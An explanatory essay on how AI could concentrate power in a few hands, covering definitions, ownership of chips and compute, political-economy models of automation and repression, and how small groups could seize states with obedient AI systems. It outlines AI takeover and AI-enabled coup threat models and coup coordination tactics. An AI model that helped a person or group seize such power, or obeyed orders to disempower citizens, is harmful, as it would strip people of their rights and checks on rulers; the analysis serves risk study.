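# Concentration of power through AI, and the case for putting democracy first in AI safety

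## What democratic institutions do, and what it means for power to concentrate

Concentration of power through artificial intelligence (AI) is the prospect that one person or a small group could use advanced AI systems to take or keep control over most other people. Rulers have always depended on soldiers to fight, officials to administer, and workers to produce and pay taxes. If machines do much of that work and obey whoever operates them, a government or a company may no longer need those people's cooperation. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, increasingly treat this as a distinct risk, and some hold that protecting democratic institutions should take priority over other safety measures. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar reported knowing of only a few dozen people working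 on the problem, at a handful of organisations.

### Power, democracy and checks

The sociologist Max Weber described power as the probability that an actor can carry out his will despite resistance. Similarly, *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) says that an actor, such as a president, a company or a state, has power if it can bring about the results it prefers even when others resist. Power in this sense is relative, because it depends on how well others can resist. A person can lose power while her rights and income stay the same, if her refusal no longer hinders someone else. For example, workers gain little by striking if their employer can run the plant without them.

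Democracy has a minimal and a liberal sense. In the minimal sense, which the economist Joseph Schumpeter made familiar in the 1940s, a country is a democracy if politicians compete for votes and the losers give up office. The liberal sense adds limits on what the winners may do: courts that can overrule them, a legislature, a free press, civil liberties, and an army and civil service that answer to the law. These limits also protect free elections, so the term "democratic institutions" covers both. An opposition that cannot publish has little chance of winning, and a government whose soldiers obey it unconditionally can ignore an election it loses.

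Checks and balances, such as vetoes and judicial review, let one holder of power stop or correct another. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes, includes formal checks, such as law and elections; checks on hard power, which exist because money, weapons and the ability to earn are spread over many people; and soft checks, such as access to information and the advantage that truth often has over lies. Each kind depends on the others, so weakening one makes the rest easier to weaken. A court order against a president, for example, has force because officials and police carry it out, and they are more likely to do so when the public is watching.

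A coup is an illegitimate seizure of a state, usually fast and by a small group. Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by people who hold office legally, for example when a government packs a court or rewrites the electoral rules in its own favour. The line between the two is unclear, and when an elected leader becomes a dictator, some experts call it a self-coup or executive coup. Hadshar notes that mature democracies almost never suffer coups, and that backsliding all the way to dictatorship is rare. Every government in that record depended on human labour, and much of the disagreement about AI and democracy is over how well the record predicts the future.

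Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of the day, and compute is the computing capacity that developers need to train and run them. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Alignment does not determine whose goals those are, so a perfectly aligned system controlled by a would-be dictator would serve the dictator. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. It matters for the concentration of power because a developer that reached this stage a few months before its rivals might pull far ahead of them.

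### When concentration becomes extreme

Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions. First, AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire great economic, political, military or ideological power. Second, the actor or group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

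Acquisition may begin with unequal access to AI models. A country or a laboratory could build a lead gradually, gain one suddenly through an intelligence explosion, or take one overnight by hacking the systems or seizing them by law or force. Data centres and advanced chips are a separate bottleneck, since a model is useless to anyone who cannot run it. Stead and Hobbs also allow for cases where equal access brings unequal benefits. A government with a security service can use a system for repression while its citizens use the same system for office work. A developer can sell its models to everyone and still keep nearly all the economic gain.

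In this account, disempowerment has political, economic, coercive and epistemic forms. The political form includes coups, democratic backsliding and the corporate capture of public bodies. People lose economic power when their labour loses its market value, or when the owner of an indispensable AI service can dictate terms to the industries and governments that rely on it. The coercive form includes automated surveillance and military superiority. In the epistemic form, an actor who controls the AI systems that people get their information from can shape what they know and believe, and therefore whether they object.

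Entrenchment, which other writers call lock-in, would set such an order apart from past tyrannies. Stead and Hobbs list several possible causes, including rulers who no longer need a coalition of generals and officials, and values that persist in AI systems after the ruler who chose them has died.

The phrase "a majority of people" could refer to the people of one country or of the world. Stead and Hobbs mean the world when they write about global disempowerment, but some of their examples, including coups, take place within a single country. No country contains a majority of humanity, so even a complete national dictatorship would not meet the global standard unless it also dominated other countries. The national reading is more useful for arguments about courts, elections and armies, which belong to particular countries.

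Hadshar defines extreme power concentration as a small number of people making all of the important decisions about the future. She writes that seizing one government would not qualify by itself, because no single institution makes all of those decisions today, not even the most powerful government in the world. A dictatorship that was secure at home but surrounded by independent rivals would therefore not meet her definition, though it would meet the national version of Stead and Hobbs's. Stead and Hobbs require that the power be hard to reverse, which Hadshar treats only as a probable consequence. A small emergency council that ran the entire world for two years and then dissolved itself would thus meet her definition but not theirs.

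Hadshar also focuses more on how power could become concentrated, and describes three dynamics that could lead to that end state. In a power grab, people use AI to seize control over existing institutions. Economic forces could also make some actors rich enough to influence those institutions at will or to bypass them. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and productive, since citizens work and pay taxes, but that reason would weaken if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. In the most extreme case, one country or company might grow faster than everyone else for long enough to own nearly everything. Hadshar calls the economic routes quite speculative, and says this last one would require demanding conditions: the actor would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade, and keep its technology from spreading.

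Hadshar calls the remaining dynamic epistemic interference, the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interest. It could come from secrecy, rapid change, AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, or deliberate campaigns of persuasion. She considers it the least studied of her dynamics and doubts that it would be enough on its own to concentrate power. The experts she spoke to disagree about which dynamic matters most, and she worries mainly about combinations of them. Wealth buys political influence, control of a government makes it easier to grow rich and to manage information, and a public that can't tell what is happening won't resist either.

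### Neighbouring ideas

Extreme power concentration is different from market concentration, the dominance of an industry by a few firms. A company that sells most of the world's supply of some product can charge high prices for it, but courts can still fine it, legislatures can tax it or break it up, and its customers can still vote. The scale also differs, as Hadshar calculated that no company earns as much as 1 percent of world output. Market concentration in AI matters here because it could be a means of acquiring power, but a large market share does not prove that anyone has been disempowered.

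Ordinary inequality already leaves many people with little say over their lives. According to Hadshar, more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Stead and Hobbs acknowledge that repression and severe inequality cause widespread disempowerment and death now. But these conditions are not permanent. Dictators die, lose wars or are overthrown by their own officers, and poor majorities sometimes win by voting, striking or rebelling.

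In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control for themselves, whereas some humans remain in charge in extreme power concentration, as both Hadshar and Stead and Hobbs use the term. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* places both kinds of outcome on a grid. One axis runs from humans holding power to AI systems holding it, and the other runs from deliberate power-seeking to outcomes that nobody planned. Both axes are continuous, and real events would probably mix the types.

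Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI systems take over human roles, is towards the emergent end of that grid. It overlaps heavily with power concentration, but Hadshar points out that it could end with no human holding power at all, and that power concentration as she defines it also includes sudden, intentional seizures. Speed doesn't reliably distinguish planned from unplanned outcomes. A small group of politicians could deliberately dismantle a democracy over ten years, while a powerful persuasion technology that spread before anyone had defences against it could disempower people within months without anyone planning it. Humans could also lose power without it becoming concentrated, since many separate AI systems might share control after an AI takeover.

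Standard classifications of AI risk do not fit every case of power concentration well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by cause into misuse by humans, misalignment of AI systems, and systemic effects that no single actor intended. It classes power concentration as systemic, which suits cases where power concentrates without anyone intending it. But a general who uses obedient AI systems to overthrow a government intends the result, so by the paper's own criterion this would be misuse. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that many risks do not fit neatly into one category. The distinction matters in practice because measures against a plotter, such as audits and divided command, differ from measures against a concentration of power that nobody planned.

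### Four hard cases

If an elected government owned the only frontier AI system in the world, it would have acquired great power through AI. But as long as courts could restrain it and voters could dismiss it, it would not have disempowered its citizens or entrenched itself, so at the national scale it would meet only the acquisition condition. This arrangement would be fragile because the formal checks on the government would have little hard power behind them, and much would depend on whether the state as a whole or one office within it controlled the system. People in other countries would have no vote in that government. If it used its monopoly to dictate terms to them and they could not catch up, even a well-functioning democracy would meet all of Stead and Hobbs's conditions with respect to most of humanity.

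A company that has become richer than most states through AI, in a country that still holds elections, also meets the condition of acquisition. Whether it has disempowered the majority is a matter of degree, and its balance sheet would not show when that had happened. A better test is whether the legislature can still tax the company, whether a court can enforce a judgment against it, and whether the state could switch to another supplier. If all three hold, the country is still a working democracy. If ministries, banks and the army all run on the company's systems and no replacement exists, elections may continue in the minimal sense but decide little, and both disempowerment and entrenchment are largely present.

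The benevolent ruler whom nobody can remove is a harder case, for philosophical reasons. Suppose AI brought him to power and his people live in great comfort. The case clearly involves acquisition and entrenchment. Stead and Hobbs's definition of power also points fairly firmly to disempowerment, because people who cannot secure any outcome against the ruler's wishes have lost their power, however well he treats them. Yet they also write that the actor must use his power to disempower others, and a ruler might hold absolute power and hardly use it. Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers would say that this makes no difference, because a person who lives at another's mercy is unfree even if the other never interferes.

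Hadshar concedes that someone who values political power only as protection against tyranny would have no complaint against a dictator who could guarantee everyone's welfare forever. Her main reply is that such a guarantee would be unreliable, because a ruler whose position is secure has no incentive to keep his promises once they become inconvenient, and people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits. The most consistent reading of the definition is that a benevolent ruler meets all of its conditions, and that it describes how power is structured without specifying how much harm that does.

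The definition does not cover a majority that uses AI to strip a minority of its rights, because the actor is neither a single person nor a small group, and most people keep their power. Only the entrenchment condition could be met, if surveillance made resistance by the minority hopeless. The act may still be among the worst things a state can do. It violates liberal democracy, though minimal democracy may survive among those who can still vote. It can also make extreme concentration easier. Officials who have built a system to watch and exclude a tenth of the population can extend it to others without building anything new, and each group that loses the vote shrinks the remaining majority.

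Across these cases, entrenchment would be the hardest condition for outsiders to verify, because people learn whether a regime is irreversible only as attempts to reverse it fail. Anyone who waits for proof of all three conditions will act too late, so most practical attention goes to acquisition, which is at least partly measurable.

### Who controls frontier AI in late 2026

The supply of chips is the most concentrated layer. Nvidia, an American company that designs AI chips, accounted for 83 percent of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. Manufacturing depends on TSMC of Taiwan, which they say makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. TSMC's share of the whole contract chipmaking market reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter, according to the market researcher TrendForce (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market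 share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Its nearest competitors, Samsung and China's SMIC, had 5.9 percent and 5.4 percent (Evertiq, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*, 2026).

Ownership of the finished chips is more widely spread. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It found that Google owned the most, thanks to chips of its own design. Stead and Hobbs attribute more than two-thirds of global capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone. That is too high to fit Epoch's data, in which Meta owned roughly a tenth and the other four companies together owned about 61 percent.

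Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the top American owners. Its estimates leave out smuggled chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported, using Epoch's data, that only three of the sixty largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026 were in China.

Most companies that build frontier models rent their compute, so they do not dominate these lists. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, has owned most of the compute it uses, and the labs inside Google and Meta presumably rely mostly on their parent companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that these five developers together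 used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 percent, and the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20 to 30 percent. Recommendation systems, smaller developers and other kinds of AI probably accounted for much of the rest.

Data centre owners have some power over the developers who rent from them, at least in principle, because they can decline to renew a contract. The owner can also be a competitor, as when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

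In the cloud market, where companies rent out computing capacity, Amazon had 26 percent in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) takes these figures from Synergy Research Group, which put the quarter's total at $168 billion. Amazon had lost three percentage points in a year and Google had gained three. SpaceX, with 3 percent, and Anthropic, with 2 percent, entered the top ten for the first time. Much cloud spending goes to ordinary business computing, so these shares are only a rough guide to AI.

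No company controls every layer. TSMC makes chips but doesn't build frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic build models largely on other companies' machines. Google comes nearest, since it designs chips, owns more compute than anyone else, runs a large cloud business and develops frontier models. Each of these companies is also subject to at least one government. In Stead and Hobbs's terms, the figures are evidence of unequal access to hardware, which is one of the means of acquisition. They don't directly show whether anyone has used that access to disempower a majority.

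The developers' share of the world's AI compute is probably rising. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for computing capacity and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Epoch AI illustrated the effect by calculating that if the top two developers began with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their capacity every year while the world total tripled, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic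 growth.

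## Why rulers have needed people, and how automation changes that

Anyone who owned most of the world's computing capacity would be very rich, but would still need other people's cooperation as long as machines could not replace it. Many political scientists and economists think democracy rests partly on this need, because people can demand something in return when a ruler depends on their work. If they are right, AI that does this work could weaken democracy even if no laws changed.

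Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the broadest version of the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They distinguish the explicit influence people have over a state, chiefly through voting, from the implicit influence they have because the state needs them. A state that needs educated workers, willing soldiers and cooperative taxpayers has reasons to school people and keep them reasonably content, whatever its constitution says. They suspect that this implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because no state has ever existed without it.

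People gain political leverage from their work only if they can withhold it, or if it is worth more when they give it willingly. Slave owners needed their slaves and Stalin needed his workers, but being needed was not enough to give either group leverage. Theories of how rulers' need for people gives those people power differ mainly over which people a ruler needs and what those people can threaten to do.

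### Whom a ruler has to satisfy

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that rulers want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the winning coalition is roughly as many voters as it takes to win an election. In a military dictatorship, it may be a few dozen generals and officials.

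The size of the coalition determines how a ruler spends money. Suppose he has 100 units, and can either divide them among his supporters or buy public goods, such as clean water and honest courts, that are worth 2 units to every inhabitant. With ten supporters, dividing the money gives each of them 10, so he pays them off and the public gets nothing. With a thousand supporters, each would get only 0.1, so he does better by providing the public goods. Public goods become the better choice above fifty supporters. Democratic leaders need more supporters, so the theory explains why democracies tend to provide more public goods even if their leaders are no kinder.

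A coalition that is small relative to the selectorate also makes supporters loyal. If a ruler needs ten people and could find them among ten thousand, each of the ten knows that a rival who took power would probably leave him out. So each supporter will settle for a modest reward, and the ruler keeps the rest.

AI could shrink the coalition by doing the work of some of its members. In the example, a ruler whose coalition fell from 1,000 people to 100 would keep providing public goods, but he would stop if it fell to 40. So people might lose much of their importance to a government before its policies changed noticeably. The theory applies less directly to democracies, because electoral law sets the size of the coalition. A president who automates the tax office still needs as many votes. AI would shrink his coalition only if it let him ignore the voters, which would require obedient soldiers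 and officials, or substitutes for them.

The statistical evidence for selectorate theory is contested. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of it weakened once they controlled properly for democracy, and the theory's creators replied with new tests. The theory is safer to use for reasoning about incentives than for predicting how much worse a given country would be governed.

### Democracy as a concession

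Rulers seldom want a larger coalition, yet many have agreed to one. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that Western elites gave more people the vote in the nineteenth century to head off unrest and revolution. An elite that feared revolt could have offered money instead, but the threat was temporary, and everyone knew that the elite could stop paying once it had passed. Voting rights made the promise of redistribution credible because they gave the poor a say over future taxes and spending.

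In a companion paper, *Democratization or Repression?*, Acemoglu and Robinson add another reason why half-measures may fail. A small concession can look like weakness and encourage larger demands, which leaves the elite to choose between force and full democracy. According to their book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2005), the elite chooses democracy when citizens can threaten serious disorder, the elite would lose too much by using repression, and nobody believes promises of lesser concessions. AI most directly affects how much the elite would lose by using repression.

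Some historical evidence supports this account. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the Reform Act of 1832, reportedly said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands adopted democratic reforms after revolutions broke out in France and parts of Germany in 1848. The timing suggests that rulers learned from their neighbours' revolutions. But the article also cites large demonstrations that led to no obvious reform.

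Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews this literature and doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause. He notes that countries with many privately owned guns are not more democratic than others. This is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, since strikes, crowds and mutinies can bring down a government even where few civilians are armed. He puts more weight on foreign wars. Governments needed mass armies and the taxes to pay for them, and found it easier to recruit men who had political rights. They passed most of Europe's universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. Industrial employers also came to depend on educated workers. Which of these causes was strongest matters little for the argument about AI, because each depends on ordinary people being useful or dangerous in large numbers, and automation could affect all of them.

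### A worked example

To illustrate the concession argument, suppose an elite with an income of 60 faces an angry population. Conceding democracy would cost it 15 in higher taxes, and repression would cost 25. If it does nothing, it has a 50 percent chance of losing everything, an expected loss of 30. An elite that cares only about its income concedes and keeps 45. If AI cuts the cost of repression to 5, the same elite represses and keeps 55.

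| The elite's choice | Loss at first | Loss if AI makes repression cheap | Loss if AI makes concession expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede democracy | 15 | 15 | 28 |
| Repress | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Do nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Cheapest option** | **Concede** | **Repress** | **Repress** |

The elite switches from concession to repression between the first two cases only because AI is assumed to make repression cheaper than concession. The people are no weaker or more docile, and if the elite did nothing, a revolt would succeed as often as before. The elite breaks even when repression costs 15, so if AI cut that cost only to 16, the elite would still concede.

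In the last column, the elite also chooses repression, but for a different reason. Force costs as much as before, but machines have taken so many jobs that voters would demand much larger transfers. AI might also make a revolt less likely to succeed. If the chance of success fell below 25 percent, doing nothing would cost the elite less than 15, and it could ignore the population even without new means of repression.

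The result also depends on the assumption that the elite cares only about income. If repression costs 5 and concession costs 15, an elite that valued its conscience or reputation at more than 10 would still choose democracy. Another assumption is that only the elite gains from AI. If citizens could use AI to organise, expose abuses and protect their communications, the cost of repression might not fall.

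### Formal models of automation and democracy

In the last column of the example, the rising cost of concession is an assumption. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) derive something close to it in *Automation and Repression*. Their model has capital owners, workers, and a state that acts for the capital owners. Machines can do any task that workers can. Workers may revolt, and if enough do, they permanently take all the capital. No worker knows exactly how strong the regime is, so each has to guess whether the others will revolt.

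The regime's chance of surviving a revolt is

(1/β) × (labour's share of income ÷ capital's share of income),

where β measures how strongly the prospect of victory motivates workers. If labour's share fell from 60 percent to 40 percent, the ratio would fall from 1.5 to about 0.67, and the chance of survival would drop by more than half. No single firm takes account of this when it replaces its staff. Capital owners therefore automate more than is good for them as a group, so long as the threat of revolt remains.

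The state can respond by limiting automation, by taxing income to pay for public goods that workers would lose if they revolted, or by repression. Repression costs a fixed share of output, while redistribution becomes more expensive as automation advances because it must make up for more lost wages. In the main version of the model, the tax rate the state would choose rises towards one half. Automation thus makes repression more attractive, and a state that represses its workers can automate further. As capital accumulates, a society may switch from redistribution to repression.

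Redistribution lasts only if repression is very costly or the threat of revolt is so weak that modest payments contain it. A strong threat makes repression more likely in this model, whereas in the older theory it won people the vote. Letting firms invent new tasks for human workers does not change the result.

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a country that is already a democracy, where the majority taxes capital owners as heavily as it can. The owners can pay for a coup and a repressive regime. When the capital stock is very large, they prefer the coup if the tax rate exceeds

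1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R),

where R is the share of output that repression costs and χ is the chance that a revolt succeeds anyway. If R is 40 percent and χ is 5 percent, they tolerate taxes of up to 43 percent. If AI cut R to 10 percent, they would tolerate only 14.5 percent, which is far less than most rich democracies collect.

The model's result depends heavily on its assumptions that capital owners act as one and care only about money, and that the army is available to anyone who can pay for it. The same paper acknowledges that governments have responded to workers in different ways. When Mexican miners feared that machines would replace them, the state repressed them, but the American authorities answered the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate miners. At present the model shows that the danger is coherent but not how likely it is, and the economists call for systematic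 evidence on how automation affects politics.

Other recent models reach different conclusions because they take elections for granted. Roy and Saha (2025), in *Democratic regulation of AI in the workplace*, model two parties that compete by promising to limit automation and share its proceeds. When automation is highly productive, the winning policy is to automate as much as possible and distribute the entire surplus among the working population, and most workers gain. Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025), in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, find that democracies may automate too little, while a regime that gave each dollar a vote might automate too much. The two sets of models differ mainly in whether the losers of an election would respect the result. Roy and Saha's parties obey the voters, while Acemoglu and colleagues' capital owners do so only as long as a coup costs more than the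 taxes. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models a further possibility, in which elites use AI to change what voters want and so need neither concede to them nor repress them.

### States that live on rents

Some governments, called rentier states, already get most of their money from a resource, usually oil, rather than from taxing their people's work. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in the 1980s, mainly from the Arab oil producers. A rentier state can buy the loyalty of important families and officers, and because it taxes its citizens little, they have less reason and less opportunity to demand a say in how it governs. In 2009 Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, using selectorate theory, found that governments facing a threat of revolution tended to cut public goods, including freedom of assembly, if their income came from resources or foreign aid, and to expand public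 goods and democratise if it came from their citizens' labour.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the comparison to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that states and companies invest in people for two reasons: people bring in money, and people can threaten their hold on power. Like Hadshar, they expect the first reason to weaken once AI companies supply most of the revenue. A school, for example, would no longer pay for itself through its former pupils' taxes. They suggest watching where governments' money comes from. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country (the OECD is a club of mostly rich democracies). Oil brings in about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

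In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) expects elites in such a world to have an incentive to undo twentieth-century reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support a universal basic income. He also sees the power to strike passing from workers to AI companies, which could withhold their systems from a whole country. He presents all this as a tail risk, a bad outcome that is possible but not the most likely one.

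Norway is a problem for the comparison. By the measure Drago and Laine propose, it already looks like a rentier state, with an oil fund that holds more than $300,000 per inhabitant, yet it is among the most democratic countries in the world. Drago and Laine reply that Norway had a stable democracy, honest officials and an active press before it found oil. They cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with relatively high levels of democracy did not. This reply is plausible, but it limits the argument, because most of the countries now building frontier AI data centres resemble Norway when it found oil in 1969 more than they resemble Equatorial Guinea.

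Even dictatorships with similar resource income can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan had fought against a long rebellion in the province of Dhofar. But Omanis got clinics and schools without getting the vote, and their welfare still depends on how seriously the ruler takes the threat of revolt.

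Some scholars doubt that oil and mineral wealth harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that most studies compared oil-rich countries with different countries that had no oil, though a country like Saudi Arabia might have been a dictatorship without oil too. They instead followed individual countries over long periods, many from before they produced any oil or minerals. They found that growing reliance on resources did not make countries more authoritarian, and some of their results suggested that it helped democracy. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect the profits that foreign companies had previously taken. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether the income from AI goes to the state, to a few companies or to many shareholders.

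On balance, the record of oil states is fairly good evidence that easy revenue helps dictators survive, but weak evidence that it destroys established democracies. This record tests only part of the claim about AI, because every oil state has still needed human soldiers, police and officials, and many have relied on foreign workers. Oil also runs out or loses its value, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil for both reasons. But competition between AI developers could drive down prices and spread the gains among their customers, leaving much less rent for anyone to collect.

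### Soldiers and officials who refuse

Rulers have needed people to carry out their orders as well as to supply money. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot harm too many of the people it recruits its police and soldiers from, because these forces might overthrow it or let others do so. Individual officers and officials also use their own judgment and sometimes refuse orders. *Liberty by Design*, a book-length online essay on governing an automated society, calls such restraints "implicit guardrails". Employees may refuse an illegal task, and those who comply may still tell the press. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg was able to leak the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had needed analysts like him to write it.

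The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how much can depend on people refusing orders. Senior officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, wanted to stop the Soviet Union from breaking up. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday residence in Crimea, declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. Formally, they commanded nearly all the country's armed forces. Boris Yeltsin, whom voters had elected president of the Russian republic two months earlier, held out in the parliament building while thousands of supporters surrounded it.

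Some tank crews went over to Yeltsin on the first day. The plotters planned for the KGB's elite Alpha unit to lead an assault on the building on the second night, but its officers were unwilling to attack. The head of the air force opposed the coup, and other commanders stalled. The assault never came. Three young men had died in the streets by the time the defence minister ordered his troops out of the city the next day.

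Yeltsin's supporters could not have beaten the Soviet army. The coup collapsed partly because its leaders could not be sure who would obey them, and each commander who hesitated gave others a reason to hesitate. The plotters were also indecisive and had failed to arrest Yeltsin when they had the chance. Refusal had not been enough in Beijing in 1989, when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. *Liberty by Design* goes too far when it claims that most soldiers would never fire on civilians.

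Refusal is thus an unreliable protection, but the possibility of it makes repression risky for whoever orders it, and that risk is a large part of the cost of 25 that the worked example assigns to repression. A commander whose drones and police robots always obeyed would know before he acted which forces he could rely on. Developers could instead train these systems to refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more consistently than frightened conscripts do. A few people would decide in advance whether to build systems that refuse such orders or systems that obey one leader, whereas in Moscow thousands of people decided on the spot whether to obey.

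How soon any of this becomes possible depends on robotics as well as software. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Drago and Laine themselves expect robots to be the bottleneck. If they are right, a government might stop needing clerks and analysts years before it could do without infantry and riot police. In that period it could automate surveillance and paperwork, which are instruments of repression, but it would still have to persuade soldiers and police to enforce its orders in the streets. The soldiers would have more bargaining power than before, though they might not use it for everyone else.

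### Votes, capital and habit

People who lost their economic importance would not immediately lose their legal rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, reassures readers that humans will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. A group can be economically unimportant and still politically strong. Retired people don't fight in wars and most don't work, yet politicians in nearly every democracy court them and protect their pensions. Voting seems to give them power that doesn't depend on their usefulness. But pensioners vote in countries where other people still staff the army, the courts and the tax office, and those people would notice if the government cancelled an election. An automated economy would put nearly everyone in the pensioners' position at once, leaving few people in those jobs.

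Owning capital could protect citizens' income better than their leverage. If most people held shares in AI companies, or a public fund held them as Norway's does, falling demand for labour need not make them poor. But a government that pays every citizen a dividend can threaten to stop paying, while citizens who receive it produce nothing they could withhold in return. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution in general replaces people's lost income by making them more dependent on the state, just as the state comes to depend less on them.

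*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of ownership that tries to avoid this weakness. Governments could give each person a unique key to a portion of computing capacity, which only that person could activate or rent out. Citizens could then withhold their share, much as workers can refuse to work. The idea addresses the right problem, but whoever owns and guards a data centre physically controls the hardware. The keys would protect people only if the hardware enforced them reliably, or if courts and police stopped anyone who tried to bypass them.

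Norms may outlast the conditions that produced them. Britain ended conscription in the early 1960s and the United States in 1973, and neither restricted the vote as a result. If universal suffrage had depended only on military need, it should have eroded somewhat. But both countries still needed workers, taxpayers and volunteers, so suffrage lost only one of several supports. Democracy may also survive because it works well. Von Knebel cites an estimate by Acemoglu and others that income per person rises by about 20 percent after a country democratises. He fears that AI would erode this advantage by helping autocrats process information, which they have traditionally done badly.

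Drago and Laine concede that cultures and institutions change slowly, but think that material incentives outweigh them in the long run. Bronze weapons were so scarce that a small elite of charioteers could dominate everyone else, and when cheaper iron allowed rulers to arm large numbers of men, power spread out again. They also draw on the historian Ian Morris, who traced hierarchy to farming and more liberal values to industry. These changes took generations or centuries. If AI replaced most workers and soldiers within a decade or two, the judges, officers and voters who grew up expecting elections would still be alive, and many would still hold office. Their habits could protect democracy for at least that long, even after rulers stopped needing people, provided that officeholders wrote the old limits into the new systems before handing over their work.

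## How a small group could seize a state with loyal AI systems

Officials who hand their work to machines could also leave out the old limits, and a coup is the quickest way to exploit that. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes in detail how this might happen. It was written for Forethought, a research organisation, and Hadshar also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, so the two works are not independent. In an AI-enabled coup, the plotters rely mainly on AI systems instead of human supporters. Davidson and colleagues think that heads of state, senior officers and leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt one, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. They don't say how many such people would want to.

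### How coups succeed without AI

Coup plotters rarely need to defeat the whole army. Davidson and colleagues cite Dahomey (now Benin), where 60 soldiers deposed President Christophe Soglo in 1967, and Ghana, where ten carried out the 1981 coup. About 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s, though French troops restored him within days. Each group won, at least at first, because the rest of the armed forces did not step in.

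In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains how a small group can be enough to take over a state, drawing on data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player wants above all to do what the others do. Officers can't easily tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains. Plotters therefore try to convince commanders that most of the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact". According to a review in Australian Outlook, he found that plotters of higher rank succeed more often, and that neither brute force nor popularity decides the outcome. The plotters in Moscow in 1991 had high rank but never created the impression that most of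 the army was with them.

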